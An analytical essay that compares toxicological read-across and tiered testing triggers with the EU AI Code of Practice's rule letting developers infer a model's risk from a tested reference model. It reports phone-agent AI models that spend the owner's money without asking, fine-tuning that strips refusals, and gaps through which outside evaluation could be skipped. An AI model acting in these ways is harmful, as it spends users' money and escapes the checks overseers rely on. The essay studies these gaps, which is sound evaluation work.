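Chemicals that may damage DNA have a separate, much lower limit. For other carcinogens, the original limits have held up fairly well. *Threshold of Toxicological Concern* (2021) examined 137 substances that cause cancer without damaging DNA directly. Excluding steroids and substances that may build up in the body, it calculated a class III limit of about 2 micrograms per kilogram a day, compared with about 1 when it recalculated the limit from the original data.

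### EPA's predictions against real tests

The most direct check on EPA's method is more than thirty years old. In the early 1990s, companies had to submit a basic set of test results for new chemicals in the European Community but not in the United States. The two governments had EPA's structure-activity team, the specialists who screen new notices, predict the properties of 144 of the European chemicals. They then compared the predictions with the test results and published a joint report (EPA (1993)).

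The team predicted some environmental properties well. Its predictions of whether a chemical would break down easily agreed with the tests 93% of the time. Its estimates of short-term toxicity were within a factor of ten of the test results for 82% of chemicals tested on fish and 71% of those tested on water fleas. It was less reliable on basic physical properties such as solubility in water, where 60 to 68% of estimates were within a factor of ten, but those properties are cheap to measure.

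The results for health effects look good only if one ignores the harmful chemicals that the team missed. In this table, "classified" means that European authorities had classified the chemical as hazardous for that effect. Some percentages come from counts in EPA's detailed results.

| Effect | Predictions that agreed with tests | Harmful chemicals missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mutations | 87% | 6 that tested positive |
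| Poisoning from a single oral dose | 85% | 18 of 21 classified |
| Skin irritation or burns | 82% | 8 of 18 classified |
| Eye irritation or burns | 78% | 10 of 26 classified |
| Skin allergy | 84% | 19 of 28 classified |
| Harm from repeated doses | 57% | 6 of 8 classified, rated at least one full level too low |

Both columns can be right because most new chemicals don't have any given effect. Calling all 140 chemicals harmless without looking at them would have matched the skin allergy tests for 112, or 80%. EPA's team matched them for 84%. The team's predictions were much more informative when it did expect an allergy. Of the 13 chemicals it named, nine were classified as allergens and two more had caused weaker reactions.

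EPA did not routinely predict irritation, allergy or single-dose poisoning, so some of these predictions were unfamiliar work. The repeated-dose result is more worrying, because EPA's reviews concentrate on longer-term harm. The team underestimated the concern for 42 chemicals, or 29%, and overestimated it for 13%. In 23 of the 42 cases, the error was small, with the team rating the concern "low" when the tests indicated "low-moderate". EPA concluded that it should consider requiring a repeated-dose test wherever it expected moderate or higher exposure.

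For mutations, the American authors put the agreement at 94% by counting 12 disagreements as correct predictions. In these cases the team had predicted mutations and the tests found none, but the authors argued that the test methods were known to be insensitive to those types of chemical. They may have been right, but no one had yet run the more sensitive tests that could settle it.

EPA's team suspected 66 of the 144 chemicals of causing effects such as cancer or damage to a developing fetus. The basic European tests did not cover these effects, so the comparison could not show whether the team was right about them. European officials were uneasy enough about this gap to consider adding tests to the basic set.

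They were not persuaded that predictions should replace the tests. One rule they considered would have let a company use a prediction to classify its chemical as dangerous, but not to avoid classification (EPA). They also pointed out that EPA's results came from highly skilled people who had worked together for years in one agency. Twelve national authorities ran the European system, and there was no reason to expect them all to make the same judgements from the same chemical structure.

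### Automated read-across

A computer can at least be consistent. EPA's scientists have developed a program called GenRA, short for generalized read-across, which finds the most similar tested chemicals and takes a weighted average of their results. If *s* is an analog's Tanimoto similarity to the target and *a* is the logarithm of its test result, then:

prediction = (s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + …) ÷ (s₁ + s₂ + …)

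A close analog carries more weight than a distant one. Anyone who runs the program with the same data and settings gets the same answer.

Beal, Gagne and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Implementing In Vitro Bioactivity Data to Modernize Priority Setting of Chemical Inventories*, using chemicals from ToxCast, an EPA database of laboratory tests on cells and proteins. They hid each chemical's result in turn and had GenRA predict, from up to ten analogs, the concentration at which the chemical begins to have biological effects. With the best settings, the prediction was within a factor of ten of the measured value for 64% of chemicals and within a factor of 100 for 89%. This is much better than chance, because the measured values ranged over more than eight orders of magnitude. But the conclusion about the invented solvent would change if it were more than 2.5 times as toxic as its analog,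 and GenRA was off by more than a factor of 100 for about one chemical in nine.

Beal and colleagues wanted to identify which of the thousands of chemicals on Canada's national list need attention first. They converted each concentration, whether measured or predicted, into the daily dose that would produce it in a person's blood. For 1,042 chemicals, they could compare this dose with the lowest dose from animal studies. The converted dose was at or below the animal dose for 95% of them, so a regulator who relied on it would usually have been cautious enough.

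That 95% measures how cautious the estimates are, not how accurate. The typical estimate was about 240 times lower than the animal figure, so a regulator who set limits this way would restrict many chemicals far more than the animal data justified. Beal and colleagues say they do not mean the estimates to replace animal data in a full risk assessment.

Even for setting priorities, the results depend heavily on the exposure figures. For 3,680 chemicals, Beal and colleagues divided the estimated dose by predicted human exposure to get a kind of margin of exposure. The margin was below 100 for 204 chemicals using median exposure predictions and for 1,559 using high-end predictions.

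ToxCast also misses some kinds of harm. It underestimates the toxicity of organophosphates and carbamates, two families of insecticides that attack the nervous system, and it has very few tests for DNA damage. A program that averages ToxCast results will have the same gaps, however similar the analogs are.

### When a small change makes a large difference

An activity cliff is aatoxicologist's term for a large difference in toxicity between two nearly identical chemicals. Hexane, a solvent that once injured many shoe and print workers, is a chain of six carbon atoms. The body converts it into a compound whose two reactive groups are the right distance apart to bind to proteins in the nerves, and people who breathe enough hexane can lose feeling and strength in their hands and feet. Pentane has one carbon fewer and does not produce that compound, so an assessor who used it to predict hexane's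 toxicity would miss the nerve damage.

Ball and colleagues explain why some sharp differences in toxicity between similar chemicals are easier to foresee than others. Chemicals that cause mutations or skin allergies often do so because a particular group of atoms reacts with DNA or proteins, and a chemist can see that group in the structure. Other chemicals do harm by binding to a receptor, a protein that normally responds to a hormone or another signal. Whether a molecule fits the receptor can depend on the position of one small group of atoms, and without detailed test data nobody can tell where in a family of chemicals the toxicity stops. Ball and colleagues found very few robust categories for predicting low or no toxicity.

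Statistical models can fail just as badly. Denison, a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, cites dichloroacetyl chloride, a highly reactive compound. EPA's models predicted that it would be about a thousand times less toxic to aquatic life than tests showed. Denison adds that such models work poorly, or do not exist, for several important groups of chemicals, including highly fluorinated compounds such as PFAS.

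Sometimes nobody has tested the right analog. In the joint study with the Europeans, EPA traced three of the 21 initial disagreements about mutations to unsuitable analogs. Six more arose because there were no useful test results on analogs, and the team had tended to rate such chemicals as a low concern. That is a natural mistake, because similar chemicals that nobody has tested have no bad results on record, just like those that passed their tests.

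One remedy is to sort a family of chemicals into groups before deciding which members to test. Patlewicz, Judson and colleagues did this for EPA in *Development of chemical categories for per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS)* (2024). They grouped PFAS by structure to identify candidates for testing, and the results could then support read-across to others in the same group.

### EPA's 2026 list of non-animal methods

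TSCA requires EPA to reduce animal testing where the science allows and to keep a list of alternatives. The June 2026 version, EPA's *List of Alternative Test Methods and Strategies (or New Approach Methodologies)*, adds GenRA, ToxCast and published frameworks for read-across. It also adds structural alerts, which are rules that flag groups of atoms associated with harm. The Analog Identification Methodology, OncoLogic and the 2010 categories document were already on the list. Many of the other entries are laboratory tests, such as putting a chemical on reconstructed human skin to see whether it causes burns.

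EPA may consider a method on the list but doesn't have to accept its result. It expects most of the methods to be used alongside other evidence, and it notes that a method suited to one purpose, such as screening, may be wrong for another. When someone nominates a new method, EPA looks at what decision it is meant to support, whether it reflects human biology and how reliably it gives the same answer. The tables describe what each method does but give no error rates, so a company has to find out how often GenRA is wrong from studies like the one by Beal and colleagues.

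The European Union is moving in the same direction. In June 2026, the European Commission published a roadmap for gradually phasing out animal testing. According to CIRS, tests on cells and tissues now dominate REACH registrations for skin and eye damage, but replacing animals entirely is still very hard for cancer and the effects of repeated doses. In the 1990s, EPA's team also did worst on repeated doses, and the European tests it was compared with did not cover cancer.

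## Whether danger can be inferred from similar AI models

AI developers in the European Union can already do something close to read-across under the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The code, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. The chapter applies to models that may pose "systemic risk", currently those that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, according to CSET. Signing the code is voluntary, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names Meta and Chinese AI companies among those that had not signed.

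### The conditions for a similar model

The Code calls the tested model a "safe reference model" and the new one a "similarly safe or safer model". A developer compares the two separately for each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks, loss of human control or help with biological weapons. A new model might therefore count as similarly safe or safer on biological weapons but not on cyberattacks, just as a chemical assessor might accept an analog for skin allergy but reject it for cancer.

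A model can serve as the reference if it has been through the Code's full risk assessment, its developer found the risks acceptable, and the European Commission's AI Office has received a report on it. A model that was on the market before the chapter came out is exempt from these three conditions. Either way, the developer must know enough about the reference model's architecture, capabilities, behavioural tendencies, safeguards and "affordances", which include the tools it can use. The Code assumes that developers know enough about their own models. To use someone else's model, a developer needs everything a full assessment would require, including the model's weights. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

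The developer then has to show three things about the new model:

- It does not reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model's scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks", tests that are quick to run, are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
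- It knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount.

The developer must allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete whatever it skipped.

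A developer that meets these conditions is no longer required to have independent outside evaluators test the model for that risk before release, or to give outsiders free access for monitoring afterwards. It does not have to publish a summary of its report on the model. If the new model is similar for every risk the developer has identified, the developer also no longer has to update the report every six months.

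The developer still has to assess the model, send the AI Office a report and justify the comparison in it. The chapter is less clear about how much testing the developer must do itself. Its rules on internal evaluations contain no exemption for similar models, but the passage on lost reference status mentions "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the assessment. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, Siméon Campos reads the rule broadly. Campos imagines a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic's large, medium and small models, at the same time. In Campos's reading, if the company can demonstrate that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has very little left to do for them.

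### How the rule compares with chemical read-across

| A sound chemical read-across | The Code's rule |
|---|---|
| The analog has good test results for the harm in question | The reference model has passed a full assessment, or was on the market before the chapter came out |
| The assessor knows the exact identity of both substances, including impurities | The developer has enough visibility into the reference model |
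| The structures are similar in the ways that matter for the harm | The developer knows of no difference likely to raise the risk materially |
| The assessor can explain why similar structure should mean similar toxicity | No equivalent |
| Quick laboratory tests may confirm that both have the same effects | The new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks |
| The assessor states the uncertainty and compares it with a limit set at the start | The developer includes a safety margin, for which the Code gives no figure |

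The Code is stricter than chemical practice in one respect, because a developer must run benchmarks on a new model before claiming that it is similar to another, whereas an assessor often has no toxicity data on a new chemical. These tests require few resources, and they can catch a model whose specifications resemble its predecessor's but which is much better at hacking.

Benchmark comparisons only work while the benchmark is hard enough. Claude Mythos Preview scored 100% on the public hacking challenges Anthropic gave it. A far more capable successor would also score 100%, so its score would be "equal to" the reference model's. The Code calls for state-of-the-art benchmarks, which should exclude one that every new model passes, but somebody has to notice in time that a benchmark no longer distinguishes between models.

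The exemption for older models is harder to defend. An analog is useful because somebody has tested it, but a model can become a reference because it went on sale before July 2025. CSET's examples of models with systemic risk, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all went on sale before then. Their developers had tested them to varying degrees, and millions of people had used them without a known catastrophe, which is some evidence that they were safe. But the United States had the same kind of evidence for the 62,000 chemicals it let companies keep selling in the 1970s.

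The condition about known differences can lead people to mistake ignorance for safety, because a developer that has hardly examined its new model won't know of worrying differences that a closer look might reveal. EPA's specialists made a similar mistake with chemicals whose analogs nobody had tested. The safety margin is supposed to cover this kind of ignorance, but the developer decides how wide to make it.

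The Code also lets developers use similarity only to show that a model is no more dangerous than another, and a developer who shows this gets lighter duties. European chemical officials trusted inference in this direction least.

In practice, the reference model will nearly always come from the same company as the new model. Developers rarely give competitors their weights, and even when a model's weights are open, the other information needed for a comparison is seldom public. Another company's test results are also hard to use. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare across companies because the methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. By contrast, a toxicologist can often use a rat study that a competitor paid for, because both companies' laboratories follow the same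 published guideline.

### Signs of its use

No company appears to have said publicly that it relied on the rule for a particular model. Companies could have done so without outsiders knowing, because a developer that relies on the rule doesn't have to publish the summary that would disclose it. The AI Office would know, because the justification goes into the report it receives.

Companies have at least prepared to use the rule. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites it as one of the grounds on which the company will not consider a six-monthly update necessary. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template for companies writing their own frameworks, which includes a section on similarly safe or safer models.

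Google has made the same kind of argument without mentioning the Code. In December 2025 it released Gemini 3 Flash, a faster and cheaper model from the same family as Gemini 3 Pro, which it had released a month earlier. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) gives no dangerous-capability results for Flash. It states that Pro had not reached any of the company's capability thresholds, called critical capability levels, and that Flash is "less capable than Gemini 3 Pro". Google DeepMind therefore relied on the results for Pro and judged Flash acceptable to release.

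Pro is a fairly good analog for Flash by the Code's standards. The two models share an architecture, their training data draws on the same source, and Google distributes them in similar ways. Google also knows more about Pro than any outsider could.

Flash is less capable than Pro overall, but not on every test. Google's developer post *Build with Gemini 3 Flash, frontier intelligence that scales with you* advertises that Flash outperforms Pro at agentic coding, in which a model completes programming tasks by itself. Flash scored 78% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. 9to5Google (2025) lists three more benchmarks on which Flash did better, including Toolathlon, which tests how well a model uses software tools. Coding and tool use are a large part of hacking, so a strict reader of the Code could say that Flash failed the requirement to score no higher than Pro on any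 relevant test.

Google could reasonably reply that a small lead may mean nothing, since a score of 78% on 500 problems has a standard error of nearly two points, and that the Code lets developers ignore minor gains. But a minor gain matters more the closer the reference model was to the threshold. The invented solvent in the previous section likewise passed only because its analog left some margin. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third party's record of a later card, quotes Google as reporting that Gemini 3 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for cyber capabilities, a warning level below the critical one.

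The assessment of Pro had uncertainties too. Google DeepMind describes its estimates of the harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse as "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. When the company applies that assessment to Flash, it keeps those uncertainties and adds another by assuming that the two models are alike.

A model's place in the product range is an even less reliable guide to what it can do. In July 2026 Google introduced 3.5 Flash-Lite, a model in its cheapest line. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber* reports that it beat 3 Flash, an older model that ranks higher in the range, on two benchmarks. It scored 54.2% to 3 Flash's 49.6% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, and 74.0% to 65.1% on OSWorld-Verified, which tests whether a model can operate a computer.

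### What scale and general scores can predict

Developers can forecast one property of a large model quite well from smaller ones. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. When a developer trains a series of models in the same way, the loss usually falls along a smooth curve as training compute *C* rises:

loss = E + A × C^(−b)

The developer estimates *E*, *A* and *b* from small training runs and uses them to predict the loss of a bigger model before paying to train it. An evaluator, however, wants to know whether the model can do something harmful, such as break into a network. The predicted loss may not show this, because a smooth fall in loss can accompany an abrupt rise in what the model can do.

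Suppose an attack takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent, it completes the attack with probability *p*⁵⁰. A model that is right 95% of the time succeeds in 8% of its attempts. At 98% it succeeds in 36%, and at 99% in 61%. A small improvement at single steps can therefore turn an attack that rarely works into one that works more often than not.

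This is a problem for the Code's comparison of scores. If a quick benchmark tests single steps with 200 questions, its standard error is about one point near the top of the scale. The developer could not tell a model that scores 98% from one that scores 99%, and might well call the difference negligible, although the second model would carry out the attack much more often. Real models can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, which makes success at the whole attack depend less steeply on single-step accuracy. An evaluator who wants to infer success at long attacks should still run some long tasks as well as short questions.

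Gains can also be very uneven across tests. Google reports that 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 54% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, up from 31% for its predecessor, 3.1 Flash-Lite. On a test of finding information in very long texts, the score rose from 60.1% to 72.2%. An assessor who had seen only the long-text scores would probably have underestimated the improvement in command-line work.

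### Eight phone agents

*Safe, or Simply Incapable* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to check a general score against behaviour in risky situations, although the risks are much milder than a cyberattack. It tested AI models that operate a smartphone for its owner, using 700 moments from more than 130 apps when the next tap could do harm. In one, the owner has asked for a song and the app requires a paid subscription. A safe model stops and asks the owner, while an unsafe one taps the button and spends the owner's money. A model may also do something irrelevant, such as tapping elsewhere on the screen, which does no harm but shows no judgement.

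Tang and colleagues counted all three outcomes for eight models, using the 684 cases that a program could score. They also measured how well each model did at ordinary phone tasks. The last column gives safe actions as a share of all relevant actions, leaving out times when the model did nothing useful.

| Model | Ordinary tasks | Took a relevant action | Safe share of relevant actions |
|---|---|---|---|
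| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.9% | 72.4% | 85.7% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 58.7% | 73.4% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | 65.8% | 88.0% |
| MobileAgent 3.5 | 52.8% | 50.7% | 31.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7% | 61.8% | 60.3% |
| MAI-UI 8B | 48.7% | 45.9% | 37.9% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 47.9% | 52.0% | 20.2% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7% | 28.5% | 66.7% |

Across the eight models, scores on ordinary tasks correlate only weakly with the share of relevant actions in which a model chose safely (r = 0.239). Chemists call a large difference in activity between similar compounds an activity cliff, and two of the models show a similar gap. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 are almost equally good at ordinary tasks, but Claude chose safely in 88% of its relevant actions and MobileAgent in 31%.

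One can also test the general score the way EPA's scientists tested GenRA, by hiding each model's safe share and predicting it from the nearest analog, the model with the closest score on ordinary tasks. This prediction is off by about 30 percentage points on average. In this small group, that is worse than ignoring the scores and guessing the average of the other seven models, which is off by about 25 points.

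With only eight models, however, a correlation of 0.239 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The observed correlation also depends heavily on AutoGLM, which is poor at ordinary tasks but chose safely in two-thirds of the cases where it did anything relevant. Without AutoGLM, the correlation is 0.71. The experiment therefore gives good reason to distrust a general score as a sign of safe behaviour, but it can't show that the two are unrelated.

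The safe share is also a measure of how a model behaves, whereas most debates about dangerous capabilities concern what it can do. Ability is easier to infer from the same data. The score on ordinary tasks correlates at 0.91 with how often a model took any relevant action, safe or unsafe, and at 0.79 if AutoGLM is excluded. A strong correlation is unsurprising here, because tapping the right button on a risky screen takes much the same skill as tapping it on an ordinary one. Designing a pathogen is less similar to the tasks in a general benchmark, so the score would probably predict that ability less well.

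The Code calls for developers to compare both capabilities and tendencies, and the phone-agent results suggest that the two comparisons need different evidence. General scores may help with capabilities, but how the developer trained the model probably matters more for tendencies. The three agents with the lowest safe shares, MobileAgent, GELab-Zero and MAI-UI, were all built for operating phones, while the general-purpose models had higher safe shares.

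A count of harmful outcomes can also make an incompetent reference model look safe. AutoGLM took an unsafe action in only 9.5% of cases, but in 71.5% it did nothing useful. Tang and colleagues warn that this kind of harmlessness may disappear as soon as a model gets better at using the screen. A developer that used such a model as the reference for a more skilful successor could therefore underestimate the successor's danger.

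### Tools, effort and further training

A model's test results depend on elicitation, meaning how hard the tester works to draw out its abilities, whereas a chemical's toxicity does not depend on the laboratory's effort. The simplest form of elicitation is repeated attempts. If a model finds a working attack in 2% of independent attempts, the chance that it finds at least one in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 18% for ten attempts and 64% for fifty. A tester who stopped at ten would probably see no working attack and might report that the model had failed, while an attacker who could pay for fifty would probably get one.

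OpenAI accounts for this by treating a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. A comparison between two models is therefore often a comparison between two lower bounds. If testers put the same weak effort into both, they may still rank the models correctly, but they can't conclude that either is below a dangerous level, because the reference model's result was already too low and the new model's developer has relied on it.

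The Code partly addresses this by requiring developers to try at least as hard as the attackers they are worried about, and to test the model with tools like those it will have in use. Many recent models, including Gemini 3 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, also let the user choose how long they "think" before answering, so one model can have several levels of ability. A fair comparison would set the new model at its highest level against the reference model at the level judged safe.

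Outside testers could catch some of these errors. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that they usually get limited access, information and time, and argues that with more access, evaluations would miss fewer dangerous capabilities. Yet the Code drops the requirement for outside testing when a developer declares its model similar, so outsiders may never test that claim. Even when outsiders do test a model, *Frontier AI Auditing* points out, they may soften their conclusions because they depend on the developer's goodwill for access to its next model. The AI Office has been able to run its own evaluations since August 2026, but according to *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026), key terms in the rules it enforces, including what counts as safe, still depend partly on the companies' own criteria.

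Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can make two identical models differ within a day. Someone with a copy of an open model can cheaply train away much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests, which leaves its abilities roughly unchanged but makes them far easier to misuse. Training on specialized material can also add ability. Alongside 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google announced 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model made for cybersecurity. A developer could hardly use an ordinary model as the reference for the cyber risk of such a variant, however much of their architecture they share. The Code lists further training, new tools and more computing power per answer among the changes that can undermine an earlier assessment.

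### What AI has in place of a mechanism

Chemists trust some analogs more than others because they know how the harm occurs. They can explain why hexane damages nerves and pentane does not, so they can predict which other solvents might also damage nerves.

A chemist can look at a molecule and see a group of atoms that reacts with DNA. A model's architecture doesn't reveal danger in this way, because two models with the same architecture can have completely different abilities. Those abilities depend on the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can look at a new model's weights and tell whether the model can write a computer worm.

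Interpretability researchers are trying to learn how the numbers inside a model produce its behaviour. They record the model's internal activity while it processes text and look for patterns that appear with a particular idea, such as a security flaw in a piece of code. They then strengthen or suppress a pattern and check whether the output changes. If it does, that is much stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation alone. If an untested model and its reference were found to use the same internal steps to find security flaws, a developer could base the comparison on something like a mechanism.

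For now, examining a model's internal activity is closer to a quick laboratory test on cells than to a theory of toxicity. Researchers have to train and run a model before they can examine it, so they can't use this method to predict the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet. A pattern found in one model may take a different form in the next, and current methods explain only part of a model's internal activity. Failing to find a dangerous pattern is therefore weak evidence that none is there. Under the Code, developers are to give evaluators access to this activity where appropriate, but none of the Code's conditions for similarity requires evidence from it.

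Training data may offer a more practical substitute. If a developer removed detailed virology from the data and the model can't look it up, that is a reason, besides its test scores, to expect the model to be poor at helping with a virus. The argument works better for specialized knowledge than for general skills such as programming, which a model can learn from almost any large collection of code. It fails if a customer can supply the missing material later.

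### Models that exceed every analog

If tests show toxicity rising steadily as a carbon chain lengthens from six atoms to ten, an estimate for a chain of eight is fairly reliable, but one for a chain of fourteen assumes that the trend continues beyond the tested range.

A new frontier model is usually like the chain of fourteen. Its developer built it to outperform earlier models, so every possible analog is weaker. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes that model as the company's most advanced for complex tasks at the time. The card reports that both it and Gemini 3 Pro had reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level. The older model's result could not have established that the new one was below the critical level, because it did not show how much capability the new one had gained.

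Under the Code, a model that scores higher than its reference model on the relevant tests does not qualify as similar unless the gain is minor. A company's flagship therefore needs a full assessment, and the shortcut for similar models applies mostly to its smaller variants. This is sensible because the models about which inference is least reliable get tested, while a developer with ten variants of one model does not have to hire outside evaluators for each.

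The risk is that small changes add up. Suppose each new version is more capable than the last by an amount its developer may fairly call minor, and the developer uses each version as the reference for the next. After ten releases, the latest model could be far more capable than the one that somebody fully tested. The Code discourages this to some extent, because a new reference model must itself have completed the full assessment and the AI Office must have its report. But the Code does not expressly require outside evaluators to have tested the reference model, so a long chain of versions could depend on the developer's own tests. Comparing each version with the last model that outsiders tested, as well as with its immediate predecessor, would close this gap.

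Another part of the Code does require developers to extrapolate. For each risk with defined capability levels, they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level any of their models has reached, and give their assumptions and uncertainties. The AI Office receives these forecasts and, later, the reports on the models. If it compared the two over several years, it could work out how often the forecasts were wrong and by how much, as the American and European governments did when they checked EPA's predictions for 144 chemicals.

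## What should trigger further testing

Predicting hazard from a similar chemical or model costs little, but sometimes the prediction isn't good enough and testing is necessary. Toxicologists usually test in tiers, running cheap tests on every chemical and expensive ones on only some. A trigger is a condition that moves a chemical up a tier, such as a worrying result on a cheap test or a large production volume.

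Tiers save a great deal of money. If the cheap test costs *c*, the expensive one costs *C*, and the trigger sends a fraction *p* of chemicals on to the expensive test, the average cost per chemical is:

cost = c + p × C

Suppose 1,000 chemicals each get a $5,000 test, and the trigger picks out one in ten for a $3 million test. The total is $305 million, compared with about $3 billion for testing every chemical fully. But if 40 of the chemicals cause cancer and the trigger picks out only 30 of them, the other ten go on sale without the test that would probably have caught them.

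A useful trigger for further testing has to correlate fairly closely with danger, and a regulator has to be able to observe it before anyone pays for the expensive test. Chemical regulators rely heavily on production volume, and AI legislators on training compute.

### Tonnage bands in the European Union

REACH's main trigger is the amount of a substance that one company makes or imports in a year. Each time a company reaches a higher tonnage band, it has to add that band's studies to the ones it already owes. The exact list also depends on how people use the substance and come into contact with it, according to reachonline.eu's *Guidance Note on Fulfilling the Requirements of Annexes VI to XI*. These are the main additions:

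| Yearly volume per company | Health studies | Environmental studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 tonne or more | Skin and eye damage, skin allergy, mutations in bacteria, poisoning from a single oral dose | Short-term harm to water fleas and algae, how readily the substance breaks down |
| 10 tonnes or more | Genetic damage in mammalian cells, a 28-day animal study, a screening study of fertility and offspring | Short-term harm to fish, effects on the microbes that treat sewage |
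| 100 tonnes or more | A 90-day animal study, harm to the fetus in one species | Long-term harm to fish and water fleas, build-up in fish, harm to soil organisms |
| 1,000 tonnes or more | Harm to the fetus in a second species, a full reproductive study, sometimes a cancer study | Long-term harm to soil and sediment organisms, sometimes birds |

Some older substances in the lowest band need even less. reachonline.eu's *Annex VII* requires only physical and chemical data, such as the melting point, unless the substance meets certain criteria, such as being predicted to be likely to cause cancer or another serious harm. A prediction that a substance is harmless can therefore remove the test that might have contradicted it. European officials worried about this use of predictions in the 1990s.

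The invented solvent, whose safety assessment relied on a single analog, shows how the bands work. In its first year the company makes three tonnes. It must provide some laboratory tests and a single-dose study, but no repeated-dose animal study, even though long-term harm was the assessor's main concern. In the third year sales reach 12 tonnes, and the company must immediately tell ECHA that it has entered a new band and provide a 28-day repeated-dose study. At 150 tonnes it also needs a 90-day study and a study of harm to the fetus.

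At 1,200 tonnes a year, the company must provide nearly everything in the table, but it may not need to do the two-year cancer study, even if solvent sales grow to thousands of tonnes. REACH generally calls for that study only if people use the substance widely or are exposed to it often, and earlier tests have also found warning signs such as mutations or abnormal cell growth.

REACH counts each company's volume separately. If ten companies each make 90 tonnes of the solvent, people and rivers may be exposed to as much of it as if one company made 900 tonnes, but none of the ten has to do a 90-day study.

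### Permission to test on animals

A company that makes or imports at least 100 tonnes of a substance a year needs ECHA's permission before it starts the higher-tier studies. In the top tonnage band, reachonline.eu's *Annex X* requires the company to submit a proposal and a time schedule. If the study would use vertebrates, ECHA publishes the proposal and gives anyone 45 days to send in existing data that might make the study unnecessary. For a new substance, ECHA has 180 days to draft a decision, and the company and the member states can comment on the draft. ECHA can approve the study, change it, add others or refuse.

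This is meant to spare animals, and it probably does, but it also means the data arrive later. A substance that reaches 100 tonnes in one year may be well past that volume by the time anyone has the results of its 90-day study.

### EPA's triggers

EPA combines volume with exposure. One of its five possible findings on a new chemical rests on both being substantial, and in 1988 EPA wrote internal guidelines for what counts as substantial. EPA's *Exposure-Based Policy under Section 5 of TSCA* starts from a volume of 100,000 kilograms a year and adds criteria such as these:

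| Who or what is exposed | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Workers, by number | More than 1,000 |
| Workers, by inhalation | More than 100 people breathing in over 10 milligrams a day |
| Consumers | Presence in a product where exposure is likely |
| General population | More than 0.003 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day through water or air |
| Surface water | More than 1,000 kilograms a year after wastewater treatment |

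When a chemical meets the criteria for human exposure, EPA typically asks for a core set of tests, usually through a consent order. EPA's *TSCA Section 5(e) Exposure-Based Policy* lists two tests for genetic damage, along with a single-dose study and a 28-day rodent study. For chemicals above a million pounds (about 454,000 kilograms) a year, EPA may also ask for studies of effects on reproduction or the fetus if it expects workers to have high exposure, or consumers or the general population to have any. Large releases to the environment can lead to tests on algae, water fleas and fish.

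Tests triggered by exposure also let EPA find out how often it is wrong when it predicts from analogs that a chemical has low toxicity. Usually nobody tests such a chemical, so a mistake would stay hidden. An exposure trigger makes companies test some of these chemicals, whereas a trigger based only on suspected harm would not.

EPA also has triggers that don't depend on volume. Since 1999 it has paid special attention to new chemicals that persist in the environment and bioaccumulate (build up in living tissue). Even a small yearly release of such a chemical can add up to a large exposure. EPA normally restricts a chemical and demands tests if half of it takes more than two months to break down and its concentration in fish reaches at least 1,000 times that in the surrounding water. At more than six months and 5,000 times, EPA may ban commercial production until the company has test results.

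Some consent orders contain a stricter trigger, a production limit. The company may make the chemical until its total output since production began reaches a stated volume, and must then stop unless it has submitted a particular study. The order for DuPont's GenX chemicals had several such limits. A company under a production limit loses sales if the study is late, whereas REACH lets a company that enters a new band keep selling while it arranges the studies. A cumulative limit also suits a persistent chemical better than a yearly one. Outsiders can't easily check compliance, though, because EPA often treats the volumes as confidential, as it did with GenX.

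### Potent chemicals in small amounts

Chemicals made in the same volume can differ enormously in toxicity, so a testing trigger based on volume may miss a potent one. Under the threshold of toxicological concern, the daily limit for chemicals of lowest concern is 20 times the limit for those of highest concern. Five tonnes of a high-concern chemical therefore contain as many doses at the daily limit as 100 tonnes of a low-concern one, yet REACH requires a 90-day study at 100 tonnes and no repeated-dose study at five.

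EPA's exposure criteria have a similar gap. The criterion for the general population is an intake of 0.003 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day, or 180 micrograms a day for a 60-kilogram adult. That is twice the 90-microgram limit for the class of highest concern, so people could exceed the limit for such a chemical without meeting EPA's criterion.

A defender of volume triggers can reply that a company knows how much of a chemical it makes before anyone has tested the chemical's potency, and an inspector can check the company's figure against invoices. Testing costs also rise with revenue, so a company doesn't have to pay for a major study before it has customers. And regulators don't rely on volume alone, since EPA can restrict a chemical at any volume if its analogs look dangerous.

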